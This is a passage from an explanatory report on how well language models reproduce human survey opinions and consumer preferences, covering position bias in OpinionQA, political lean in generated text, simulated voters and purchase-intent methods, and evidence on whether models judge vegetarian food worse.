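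They first looked at how evenly the answers were spread. People split almost equally when asked their sex, but nearly everyone says no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A model that reflects the population should therefore spread its answers on the first question and concentrate them on the second. The base models spread their answers about equally on both. The spread depended much more on the model than on the question, which suggested that the wording of the options had little effect on the answers.

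Much of the difference between models came from a bias toward the answer labelled "A". The researchers measured this bias by presenting the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders when there were too many, and counting how often each model chose "A". With two options, an unbiased model would choose "A" half the time. Every model deviated substantially from its expected share, and the smaller models, with a few billion parameters or fewer, deviated most. Tuned models showed about as much bias as base models. GPT-2 could therefore appear to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on which sex was listed first.

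Averaging over all the orders of the options cancels the habit. If a model always chooses "A", it answers "male" in one order and "female" in the other, and the average is an even split. Any preference that remains after averaging must be a response to the content of the options. The base models' averaged answers were close to even on every question, regardless of model size.

The tuned models responded to the content of the questions, since their averaged answers were more even on some than on others. But tuning did not consistently bring their answers closer to the census, and only models with more than 70 billion parameters clearly improved. GPT-4 resembled the population most, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

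Near-even answers give a misleading picture of whom a model represents. The table adds two groups to the earlier example. Evenness here is normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all options are equally popular.

| The group's answers | Evenness | Score of random answers | Score of a model answering 99/1/0/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/25/25/20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
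| 50/30/15/5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80/10/5/5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Random answers score 0.95 for a group that is almost evenly divided and 0.62 for one whose members mostly agree with each other. A researcher who did not know the answers were random might conclude that the model reflected the first group's opinions and neglected the second's.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew questions that OpinionQA uses and in two international surveys. The more even a group's answers were, the closer the models seemed to be to it. People with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most even answers within their categories, and the base models had matched these groups best. People over 65 and the widowed gave the least even answers within theirs. The ranking of groups in the 2023 results can therefore be explained without assuming that the base models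 reflect anyone's opinions.

### How much the objection explains

Santurkar and colleagues had also worried about the order of the options, so they repeated their analysis with each question's options in one random order. The scores fell slightly, but mostly the same groups had the best and worst scores. This shows that the pattern did not depend on Pew's original order, but it does not answer the objection, because random answers get the same score in any order. Averaging over all the orders is a better test, since it shows how little of a model's answer depends on the content.

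The objection is weaker for the tuned models. If their answers were spread almost evenly across the options, they should have resembled those of low-income moderates, as the base models' answers did, rather than those of wealthy liberals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift could also come from the models' tendency to favour certain answer labels and positions. This is possible, but the main trends across groups persisted when the options were randomly reordered, and it is hard to see why a preference for the letter "A" would favour liberal answers once the letters no longer followed Pew's order.

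The very confident answers of text-davinci-003 also differ from random ones, which have no content to get right or wrong. A confident model's score depends heavily on which option it chooses. The last column of the table shows that such a model scores best for groups that mostly agree, provided that it chooses their favourite option. If it instead put 99% on the last option and 1% on the third, its score for the 80/10/5/5 group would fall from 0.89 to 0.12.

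Three models in the critical paper were partial exceptions to the pattern. On the Pew questions in their original order, how closely Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models matched a group did not depend on how even the group's answers were. These three were trained with more computing power than the other models in the paper. With results averaged over the orders, at least the Llama 2 model appears to have fit the pattern, and the paper's overall conclusion covers all its models. Still, the exceptions were large tuned models, the kind companies now use.

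Even where the objection is right, older people's low scores still reflect a real gap. A model that answers at random is further from people who mostly agree with one another than from people who are divided, and a company that used it to predict the first group's answers would make larger errors. But the low scores would not show that the model reflects some other group's opinions instead. Adding more text by older people to the training data might therefore do little, because such a model's answers hardly depend on the question.

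### Default opinions in newer models

The objection concerns probabilities read off answer letters, which researchers can avoid by having the model write out its answer. Another reason to do so is that the two methods can disagree. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases in which the letter probabilities favor one answer as the most likely for a group, while the percentages the same model writes out favor another.

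*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of written text, combined real requests for help with writing, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. The researchers sent 1,000 versions of the request for each issue to eight models from 2024, and another language model classified each resulting text as for, against or neutral. On 500 texts that they had labelled by hand, the classifier almost never confused a text in favour with one against.

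The models took a clear side on many issues even though the requests were neutral. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable texts on 111 of the 212 issues. Some of these leanings are unsurprising, since few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. But the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

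On 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with the opinions of American voters who had used the website iSideWith. They scored opinion on a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour). The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On half of the issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the largest models from each company scored between −0.51 and −0.47.

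The models' Democratic lean appears to be real, at least on these 20 issues, which may not be typical. Random answers can't explain it, because a model that wrote for and against each issue equally often would score zero every time and would seem closer to whichever party was more divided. These models often scored far from zero, and the task had no answer options whose letters or order could have biased them. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the study compared only parties, so it can't show whether the models' texts match the views of older, widowed or poor people.

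*Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) reports that prominent models lean towards what it calls progressive collectivism on questions with agree-or-disagree scales, and that newer models lean that way more strongly and consistently.

A model's lean can nevertheless depend on the task. In experiments for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), several models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, rewrote people's posts on contested topics such as feminism and abortion. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, but when they improved people's posts about atheism, they tended to make the posts less favorable to it. A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot's descriptions of a product will lean the same way as the opinion it gives when asked.

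### Which groups newer models match worst

In most of the recent comparisons of groups, researchers describe a group in the prompt and ask the model how its members would answer. This measures the model's predictions about the group, not the model's default opinions. It is more useful for a consumer panel, but it is not a straightforward repeat of the 2023 results.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that compares a model directly with random answers. It divides the model's distance from the human answers by the distance of random answers, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. A perfect prediction scores 100 and random answers score 0. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages, ignoring the order of the options. For the group that answers 50/30/15/5, the distance is 0.49 for the model answering 99/1/0/0 and 0.30 for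 random answers, so the confident model would score about −63. (The benchmark itself divides by an average over each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.) This score puts the confident model about 63 points below random answers, whereas OpinionQA's measure barely separated the two.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On questions that Hu and colleagues chose because groups answered them differently, five of the best models predicted particular groups less well than the whole population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, about 5 each for political groups and religious denominations, 4.5 for income, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. Religion remains difficult, as it was in 2023, while age has become one of the easier traits. These averages cover whole categories, so they do not show whether the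 models are worse at predicting the devout or the secular.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning changes which questions are difficult. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as opinions became more divided and disappeared at an evenness of about 0.8. Above that, tuning made the predictions worse. The advantage that evenly divided groups had with base models therefore does not always hold, and a tuned model may have more trouble with a group whose members disagree.

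Other results also suggest that the oldest group's disadvantage has faded in better models. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which scores four age groups separately, scores for over-65s were 6.8 points lower than for people under 30 with the small model OLMo 2 7B, but only 0.4 lower with Claude 3.5 and 0.2 lower with Llama 3.2 90B. In *SocioBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about citizenship was 46% for people aged 66 and over and 44% for those aged 18 to 25, a difference well within the margin of error.

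The evidence also does not consistently show that models predict wealthy or majority groups better. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, the average score was 82.3 for people earning $100,000 or more and 83.8 for those earning between $30,000 and $50,000. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that a model predicted men and women about equally well. The model underestimated agreement within racial groups, and did so more severely for White people. However, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that race was the trait its model handled worst and the one most sensitive to prompt wording.

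Some researchers have concluded that it is a mistake to look for a consistently neglected group. They reject the idea that models mainly reflect the opinions of dominant groups, which Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) call the social bias hypothesis in *Synthetic social data*. The main evidence against it comes from *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), by Boelaert and colleagues. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, into 687 small groups by country, year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then had models answer questions as members of each group about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust in other people.

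The models gave nearly the same answers for everybody. On happiness, the typical distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in the answers of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. When a model hardly distinguishes between groups, it is least accurate for the group whose answers are furthest from its usual answer. That usual answer may be close to retired people's on one topic and to students' on another. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, a group's distance from the model's average answer accounted for more of the error than the group's demographic traits did. Boelaert and colleagues call this pattern machine bias. The bias is large on any given topic, but its direction varies randomly between topics.

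The finding has held up in newer models. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey questions to test models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemma 4, using both letter probabilities and written answers where possible. It compared the models with a simple rule that predicts the same answer for every group, the average across all groups. The rule was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method. The rule can't replace a survey because it needs the survey results, but the comparison shows how little the models' predictions gained from the descriptions of the groups.

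Some of the newer models varied their answers as much as real people do, or more, but the differences were mostly between the wrong groups. da Silva and colleagues tested whether pairs of groups that were far apart in the survey were also far apart in the model's answers. The median correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For instance, a model might give very different answers for older and younger people on a question where the real difference is between employed and unemployed people. The test covers only four questions in five countries, all with English prompts, so the result may not apply to every subject.

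General progress in AI has not clearly solved the problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered survey questions on eight issues for a simulated Korean population. GPT-6 Sol missed the real answers by 31 percentage points on average, and the much older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini missed them by 30.

The 2023 list of poorly matched groups is therefore not a reliable guide to current models. The age gap has shrunk in several of them, but gaps by religion remain, and the results depend heavily on the topic. None of these studies includes vegetarians, and there is no good reason to assume that models predict them especially badly just because there are few of them.

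### What carries over to food

The food experiments are much less exposed to the objection than OpinionQA. Thomas and colleagues asked models to choose between two products or recipes and shuffled the order within each pair. A model that always chose the first option would be right about half the time, whichever kind of food people preferred, so this habit would pull accuracy towards 50% but couldn't create a preference for meat.

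Position bias could still explain part of the drop on vegetarian recipes, where GPT-4o did no better than guessing. If GPT-4o could judge a beef stew against a pork chop but not one lentil dish against another, it might have defaulted to the dish in a particular position, which would give an accuracy of about 50%. The drop would be real, since the predictions would be useless, but it would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for meat. A researcher could test this by showing the model every pair in both orders and counting how often its choice changes.

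Shuffling also works less well in a small sample. Among the 24 pairs in which both dishes were vegetarian, a model that always chose the first dish would get between 7 and 17 right about 98% of the time. All six models fall within that range. If they all saw the pairs in the same order and tended to choose the same position, a single shuffle could by chance have put most of them below 50%. Position is unlikely to explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's 29% on willingness to buy meat substitutes, because with 82 pairs, favoring one position would very rarely produce so low a score. The model must have been responding to something in the ingredients or nutrition labels.

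The part of the objection about evenly divided groups does not apply to the food results, because random choices have an expected accuracy of 50% however much the tasters disagree. Pairwise accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it ignores disagreement.

The objection does weaken the support that the survey research gives to the food results. If the base models matched older people poorly mainly because older people agree with one another, this is no precedent for a model misjudging vegetarian food. The one lean that looks solid in models' written text, in favour of cutting carbon emissions, does not support the claim of an omnivore bias either. If anything, models with that lean might be expected to favour plant-based food, though nobody has shown that opinions on climate policy carry over to predictions about taste.

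The objection would matter a great deal to anyone who repeated OpinionQA with questions about food. Suppose a survey asks how likely people are to order a beef burger, with four options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Vegetarians' answers split 0/0/5/95 percent, and meat-eaters' split 40/30/20/10. Random answers would score 0.52 for vegetarians and 0.83 for meat-eaters, which would look like a bias toward meat-eaters. If the survey asked about a new brand of tofu instead, vegetarians might split 30/25/25/20 and meat-eaters 5/5/10/80. The same random answers would then score 0.95 for vegetarians and 0.62 for meat-eaters, which would look like a bias toward vegetarians. A researcher would have to report the score of random answers for each group next to the model's score before concluding whose tastes the model reflects.

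## The case for using language models as consumer panels

Supporters of synthetic respondents argue that a language model has learned from the writing of many kinds of people, so describing a person to the model can lead it to give the answers that such a person would probably give. This argument does not require the model's default opinions to match the public's. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), marketing researchers have proposed these simulated samples mainly for early work, such as pretesting and pilot studies. The most impressive results concern elections and personal care products. The evidence on food is more limited, and some of it is discouraging.

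### Simulated voters and economic subjects

In *Out of One, Many*, an influential early study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that a model has many biases, not just one, and that the right description selects among them. To test this, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. Each background was a short first-person text giving the respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other traits. It ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers checked which candidate's name GPT-3 gave the higher probability of coming next.

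GPT-3 picked the candidate each person reported voting for in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, an election held after its training data ended. The correlations between predicted and reported votes were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. For independents who leaned towards neither party, however, the correlations were 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. In 2020 the model picked the right candidate for 53% of these independents, which is hardly better than chance.

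Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also expect independents to be hard to predict, because they are the most torn between the parties and the least interested in politics. That is fair, but it also suggests why the overall figures are so high. The descriptions given to GPT-3 included party and ideology, and anyone who knows that a person is a strong Republican can guess their vote. GPT-3 was right 97% of the time among strong partisans. Independents' descriptions reveal much less about how they will vote. Similarly, the word "vegetarian" in a persona prompt makes it easy to predict that someone will refuse ribs, but it is little help in predicting which of two bean burgers they will prefer.

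*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) presents a similar idea from economics. It compares a language model to *Homo economicus*, the simplified rational person of economic theory, and calls it *Homo silicus*. A researcher can give the model preferences, put it in a situation and see how it responds. In one example, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people in a 1986 study called this unfair. GPT-4 always rated the increase unfair when given left-wing political views, and judged it less harshly when given conservative or libertarian ones.

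In about half of the combinations of political view and price, all 100 of GPT-4's answers were identical, so the simulation was a poor guide to how much people disagree. Horton and his two coauthors recommend using simulations as pilots, to show whether the wording of a question matters or which effects are worth looking for, and then confirming the results with real people. They disclose that Horton advises Anthropic and that all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

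### Turning written answers into ratings

The strongest evidence for simulated consumers comes from Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys, each about a different idea for a personal care product, with 150 to 400 American participants per survey and 9,300 in total. Participants saw a slide describing the product, often with a picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it.

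The researchers created a synthetic participant for each real one. They showed GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same slide and prompted it to answer as a person with the real participant's age, gender, location, income and ethnicity, or as many of these as the survey had recorded.

When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. The similarity score is 1 minus the largest gap between the shares of human and model answers at or below any point on the scale. For example, if 25% of people answer 3 or lower and the model always answers 3, the gap is 75 percentage points and the similarity is 0.25. GPT-4o's actual score was 0.26. Prompting the models to use the top of the scale made the spread of answers somewhat more realistic, but it also made the models worse at telling popular products from unpopular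 ones.

Maier and colleagues therefore let the model answer in words and converted the words into ratings afterwards. They call the method semantic similarity rating. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it, but it's a little expensive."
2. A second program, an embedding model, turns the reply into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
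3. The same program does this for five reference statements, one for each rating, which range from a purchase being very unlikely to very likely.
4. The researchers measure how similar the reply is to each statement, subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.62. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total gives 0%, 6%, 18%, 41% and 35%, a spread of ratings with an average of about 4.1. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18% and 23%, because even opposite statements about buying something are quite similar as text. The researchers repeated the conversion with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

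The method made the spread of answers much more realistic. GPT-4o's similarity to the human answers rose from 0.26 to 0.88, and Gemini's from 0.39 to 0.80.

### What the 90% figure means

A company usually cares more about which product is most popular than about the spread of ratings, so the natural test is to correlate each product's average synthetic rating with its average human rating. Across the 57 products, this correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4o, so the synthetic averages accounted for about half of the variation in the human averages.

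Even a second survey of people would not exactly reproduce the first, especially since nearly all the products had averages close to 4. To estimate how closely a repeat survey would match, Maier and colleagues randomly split the participants in each survey into two halves and correlated the 57 averages from one half with those from the other. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the mean correlation as the ceiling. The correlation between the synthetic averages and those of one human half was about 90% of this ceiling for both models.

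A score of 100% would therefore mean that the model did as well as another survey with half as many participants. A perfect prediction would score higher, because both human halves contain random error. A forecaster who knew each product's true average would correlate with either half at the square root of the ceiling. The published figures imply a ceiling of roughly 0.75 to 0.8, so this forecaster would score about 112% to 115%. The method achieved about 80% of what was possible, which is still impressive for models with no training on the surveys.

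The table shows the percentage of the ceiling that each way of asking reached, with the similarity of the spread in brackets. In the third row, the model that wrote the reply also converted it into a number, guided by some examples.

| | GPT-4o, slide | GPT-4o, text only | Gemini, slide | Gemini, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a number | 81.7% (0.26) | 89.6% (0.36) | 80.2% (0.39) | 67.5% (0.45) |
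| Reply converted by similarity | 90.2% (0.88) | 82.5% (0.84) | 90.6% (0.80) | 73.0% (0.80) |
| Reply converted by the model | 84.7% (0.72) | 69.2% (0.64) | 92.1% (0.59) | 73.5% (0.62) |

The similarity method always gave the most realistic spread, but it did not always rank products best. When GPT-4o was given only a written description, asking it for a number produced better rankings. This matters for a food developer who has a recipe but no packaging yet.

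A realistic spread of answers can also be misleading. When the researchers left out the personal descriptions, Gemini's similarity to the human answers rose to 0.91, but its percentage of the ceiling fell to 15.5%, or 50% with the most favourable set of reference statements. It gave almost every product the same favourable ratings. People's ratings also varied little between products, so Gemini's answers resembled theirs but contained little information about which product was better.

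The models used what was on the slides. The researchers trained a conventional statistical program on half of the surveys, using the participants' traits and each product's category, price tier and source. The program reached 65% of the ceiling on the other half, compared with 88% for GPT-4o with the similarity method.

### Results for groups, and who supplied the data

The 90% figure describes averages over all participants. Maier and colleagues also compared groups, with mixed results. The youngest and oldest participants were less likely than the middle-aged to say they would buy a product. GPT-4o reproduced both differences, while Gemini reproduced only the difference for the youngest. Both models also gave lower ratings when the persona had money problems, as real participants did, but GPT-4o lowered its ratings too much for one description of financial difficulty.

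The models did less well on gender and region, although neither made much difference to people's ratings. Only nine of the surveys recorded ethnicity, and the researchers conclude that the models did not consistently reproduce its effects. They warn against treating personas as a reliable proxy for every subpopulation. The surveys did not sort people by diet, so the 90% figure is not evidence about vegetarians.

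The method's developers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consulting firm PyMC Labs, and have a commercial interest in it. The surveys came from a "leading personal care corporation" that the paper does not name. PyMC Labs has since promoted a "Synthetic Consumers Platform" built on the research. Colgate-Palmolive uses "digital consumer twins" to test dozens of product ideas at a time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI Focus Shifts to Innovation at Colgate-Palmolive*. These interests don't make the results wrong. However, the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements might work less well on others.

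*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a later paper, suggests that which method works better depends on the kind of question. It compares the similarity method with a language model's own ratings on texts written to express a particular rating. For purchase intent, the similarity method recovered the right rating 70% of the time and the language model 57%. For satisfaction, the figures were 36% and 70%. A question about how much someone enjoyed a burger is probably closer to satisfaction than to purchase intent.

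Maier and colleagues also consider the models' written replies useful because they contain more detail than most people's comments. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, checked whether models' reasons resemble people's. They asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings, then had models simulate the explanations. The simulated reasons sounded plausible but often repeated the product description instead of identifying what had attracted or put off the respondent. A firm that lowered its price because of such comments might fail to fix the real problem, such as an unpleasant texture.

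### How much people would pay

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) tested whether models could estimate what people would pay for a product feature. (Brand and Ngwe work at Microsoft.) It used conjoint analysis, in which participants repeatedly choose between versions of a product that differ in price and other features. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each feature and each extra dollar affects the choices. In a pilot with an early OpenAI model, the estimate was 1.647 for fluoride in toothpaste and −0.484 for each dollar of price. Dividing 1.647 by 0.484 gives $3.40, the price increase that would cancel the appeal of fluoride. An earlier study of real consumers found $3.27.

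The results of the main experiments were less favorable. Brand and colleagues surveyed about 300 people for each of five product studies and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo similar choices. The model's answers implied that fluoride was worth $8.20, compared with $2.60 from people's answers. For laptops, the implied values for storage and memory were fairly close to people's, but the model's answers implied a negative value for a larger screen, which people liked.

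Unfamiliar features caused some of the largest errors. For laptops that cost $1,000 to $1,400, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses put the value of a built-in projector at about $1,074, more than three times what people would pay. Its responses also gave pancake-flavoured toothpaste a positive value, while people would have wanted about $7.00 off the price to accept it instead of mint.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on answers from an earlier survey of the same kind of product. After training on answers about ordinary laptops, its value for the projector closely matched people's. After training on answers about ordinary toothpaste, its value for the pancake flavour became −$2.40. This still understated people's dislike, but it would have been enough to stop a company from expecting a success. Better models may also bring some of this improvement, since GPT-4o's value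 for the projector was about $333 without fine-tuning, very close to the human figure.

Fine-tuning did not carry over from one product to another. Training on laptop data made the estimates for tablets worse on brand, storage and memory. If the same is true of food, a company with tasting records for burgers might use them to predict reactions to a new burger, but should not expect them to help with cheese.

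The model also exaggerated some differences between groups. People earning less than $50,000 and people earning more than $150,000 declined to buy a laptop about equally often, 49% and 47% of the time. Given personas from the same two groups, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 95% and 34% of the time. Fine-tuning moved the model closer to the average customer but lost most of the difference between women and men. Women valued a MacBook at $249 more than the Microsoft alternative and men at $50 less, while the tuned model's figures were $57 and $45 more.

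Brand and colleagues have since become more cautious. Their October 2025 abstract described the estimates as realistic and comparable to those from human studies. The April 2026 version describes them as sometimes comparable but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and recommends using models to supplement human studies. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), by other economists, reports that fine-tuning and more information about each person both improved predictions, but that accuracy varied between goods and between demographic groups.

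### Models as food consumers

The most optimistic claim about food comes from Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for predictive insights in food policy and behavioral interventions*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict the results of dietary interventions, such as giving diners information or changing how a canteen presents its dishes. The model correctly predicted the direction of about 80% of the effects, which was better than meta-regression, a standard statistical method for combining the results of many studies.

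The 2024 preprint by Kaiser and colleagues also reports a less encouraging result. They collected 208 effects from 74 published papers and tested the model on 41 that they had kept out of the fine-tuning. The model was right on 79% of those, but on average it was right on 55% of 12 effects from unpublished experiments. Always predicting the more common direction would have scored 50%.

Twelve effects are too few to show how far accuracy dropped, and 55% could easily be bad luck. Still, the unpublished experiments are the fairer test, because the model could not have been trained on them, while its training before fine-tuning may have included some of the published papers. The researchers also seem to have divided the effects at random between training and test sets. Since many papers contributed several effects, the model may have been trained on one result from a paper and tested on another.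 Two of the 12 new effects involved financial incentives, which were rare in the training data. That explains some of the lower accuracy, but a policymaker with a new idea would face the same problem.

These predictions are about how people respond to a policy, not whether they like a food. A model could correctly predict that smaller plates reduce waste but fail to predict whether people would find a lentil loaf bland. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) reviews a study closer to ordinary market research, in which Estevez and colleagues used several models to reproduce survey answers about drinking and buying beer. In their own experiment, France and Albinsson asked students and models for associations with five American cities. The topics overlapped considerably, but the models' answers differed from the students' in style and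 in how they varied.

Photographs give models a little more information. *FoodSense* (2026) compares models' and people's ratings of taste, smell, texture and sound from pictures of food. The average human rating for taste was 3.88, with a standard deviation of 0.50 between foods. The general-purpose model InternVL2.5 averaged 4.49 with a standard deviation of only 0.08, so it gave nearly every food the same high rating. This resembles the chatbot that praised brownies made with worm meal. Gemma 3's average of 3.85 was close to the human average, but its ratings varied only half as much.

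TasteBench is still the best evidence for using models as tasters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on it as one member of the panel, whereas the best model in the 2025 experiment with NECTAR's data had done no better than a rule based on fat and salt.

### The argument from cost

Supporters have a strong economic argument that does not depend on models being as good as people. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) estimates that a conjoint study of one product takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks, and proposes surveying about a tenth of the usual number and simulating the rest. The newsletter post by hugobowne, *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, gives a much higher figure for a consumer survey. The word "Replaced" is an exaggeration, because Maier and colleagues compared their models with surveys that people had already answered. Argyle and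 colleagues paid $75 for 15,626 simulated voters, or about half a cent each, and prices have fallen considerably since.

A large company can choose between a language model and a consumer panel, but a small one often has no realistic way to run a panel. Maier and colleagues expect their method to give smaller firms information that they could not otherwise afford. If they are right, a model that is less accurate than a panel of 100 people is still worth using when it is better than the firm's own guess.

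Suppose a firm has to choose between two recipes, and the better one would earn it $20,000 more. Choosing at random would earn $10,000 of this on average, and following a model that is right 65% of the time would earn $13,000. The model's advice is therefore worth $3,000 and costs a few cents. A panel that is right 90% of the time would be worth $8,000, so the firm should not pay $10,000 for one.

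By the same calculation, GPT-4o's advice would have been worthless for recipe pairs with a vegetarian dish, where it was 49% accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 40% accurate on those pairs, and its advice would have cost the firm $2,000 on average. A firm without a panel has no easy way to find out that a model's advice is worse than guessing.

The argument also leaves out that the people who make the food can taste it for free. If a small firm has already cooked both recipes, the TasteBench result suggests that the model's prediction is worth about as much as one more person's opinion in the kitchen. Staff may be worse judges than recruited tasters if they have become used to the product or want it to succeed. The model saves much more before anyone has cooked anything, because it can rank hundreds of recipes in an afternoon.

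### Judgments about food without tasting

The most common objection to using language models as consumer panels is that a model has never tasted anything. Its training text contains many judgments about food, but not the experiences that led to them.

The reply does little to weaken the results of Maier and colleagues, because their human participants had not used the products either. They judged a description and perhaps a picture, and the model had the same information. A food company does similar research when it asks shoppers whether they would buy a "smoky black bean burger" before it has made one.

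A tasting, by contrast, gives people information that is not in the description. Two burgers with the same ingredients can differ in texture because one manufacturer processed the protein differently, and a taster will notice. Supporters can answer that a model does not need to taste the food if it has learned how people tend to rate products with particular ingredients. TasteBench gives this answer some support, since Gemini had only labels and photographs to work from.

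How much a model can learn this way depends on how much people have already written about the product. Maier and colleagues think their method worked for oral care because people discuss such products at length online, and they do not expect it to produce valid preferences where such discussion is sparse. By that reasoning, a model should do better with another bean burger than with bacon made from a newly cultivated fungus, which nobody has reviewed yet, even though the developer of the fungus bacon needs the prediction more.

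## Why a model may learn the majority's tastes better

A language model could learn the majority's tastes better because of its training text, the people who rate its answers, or the way developers combine those ratings. Thomas and colleagues did not test these explanations and only note that their food results agree with earlier work on opinions and restaurant reviews. The explanation about combining ratings has the strongest support, since anyone can check the mathematics, but it poorly explains why models ranked vegetarian recipes so badly. The training text is a more likely cause, although the evidence is indirect.

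### What people write about food

The simplest explanation is that people write less about vegetarian food. The companies behind the six models do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't check this. The recipe experiment offers a rough estimate. Vegetarian dishes filled 178 of the 1,000 places in its 500 pairs, or about 18%. If that share held for all 522,517 recipes on Food.com, that site alone would have about 93,000 vegetarian ones. The researchers did not choose the pairs to measure this share, so the true figure may be quite different. Still, 93,000 recipes would hardly be a shortage, even if a model had seen few reviews of a particular dish, such as nut roast. Meat dishes that are equally rare, such as rabbit stews, could help test the explanation. If models ranked those badly too, scarcity would be a good explanation.

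People also write about vegetarian food differently. In two British experiments, psychologists gave omnivores and vegans the names of 20 dishes and asked for at least five words or phrases about each. Half the dishes contained meat, and the other half were plant-based counterparts, such as a falafel burger in place of a beef burger. They then measured how much of each description was about eating and enjoying the food ("rich", "treat") and how much was about other matters, such as ingredients or health ("protein", "healthy"). The table gives the average share of enjoyment words in the second experiment, which had 436 omnivores and 407 vegans. The first, with 220 people, showed much the same pattern.

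| | Meat dishes | Plant-based dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Omnivores | 47% | 29% |
| Vegans | 29% | 40% |

Each group used more words of enjoyment for its own kind of food. Omnivores most often described the meat dishes as "tasty", "spicy" and "filling", and the plant-based dishes as "healthy", "vegetarian" and "vegan". Vegans called the plant-based dishes "tasty" almost as often as "healthy".

Suppose that vegans write 5% of all text about food and that everyone writes as these people did. Words of enjoyment would make up about 46% of descriptions of meat dishes and 30% of descriptions of plant-based ones. Vegans presumably write more than 5% of the text about vegan food, but this would not remove the difference, because even they used fewer such words for their own food than omnivores used for meat. A model trained on this text would learn that lentil dal is healthy and contains lentils, but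 it would learn less about what makes one dal nicer than another. It would therefore have trouble ranking two vegetarian dishes, but would not necessarily favour meat, which is roughly what the recipe experiment found.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not involve a language model. The participants also described dishes from their names, whereas recipe reviewers have usually eaten the dish. Some names, such as "vegan lasagne", may have prompted participants to mention ingredients.

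There is better evidence that models pick up reviewers' wording habits. Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky (2023), in *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews*, analysed 2.1 million Yelp reviews of about 16,000 restaurants. After controlling for price, average star rating and the neighbourhood's income and racial diversity, they found that reviewers were more likely to describe immigrant cuisines than American food as "authentic", and more likely to describe Asian and Latin American food as exotic. Reviewers also commented more on low prices and hygiene at Asian and Latin American restaurants than at European ones, even when the Asian restaurants were among the most expensive.

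The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write 58,000 reviews of imaginary restaurants. It too described immigrant food as authentic, and Asian and Latin American food as exotic. It mentioned cleanliness more often for Asian restaurants than for European ones, as people did, but used words like "dirty" slightly less often.

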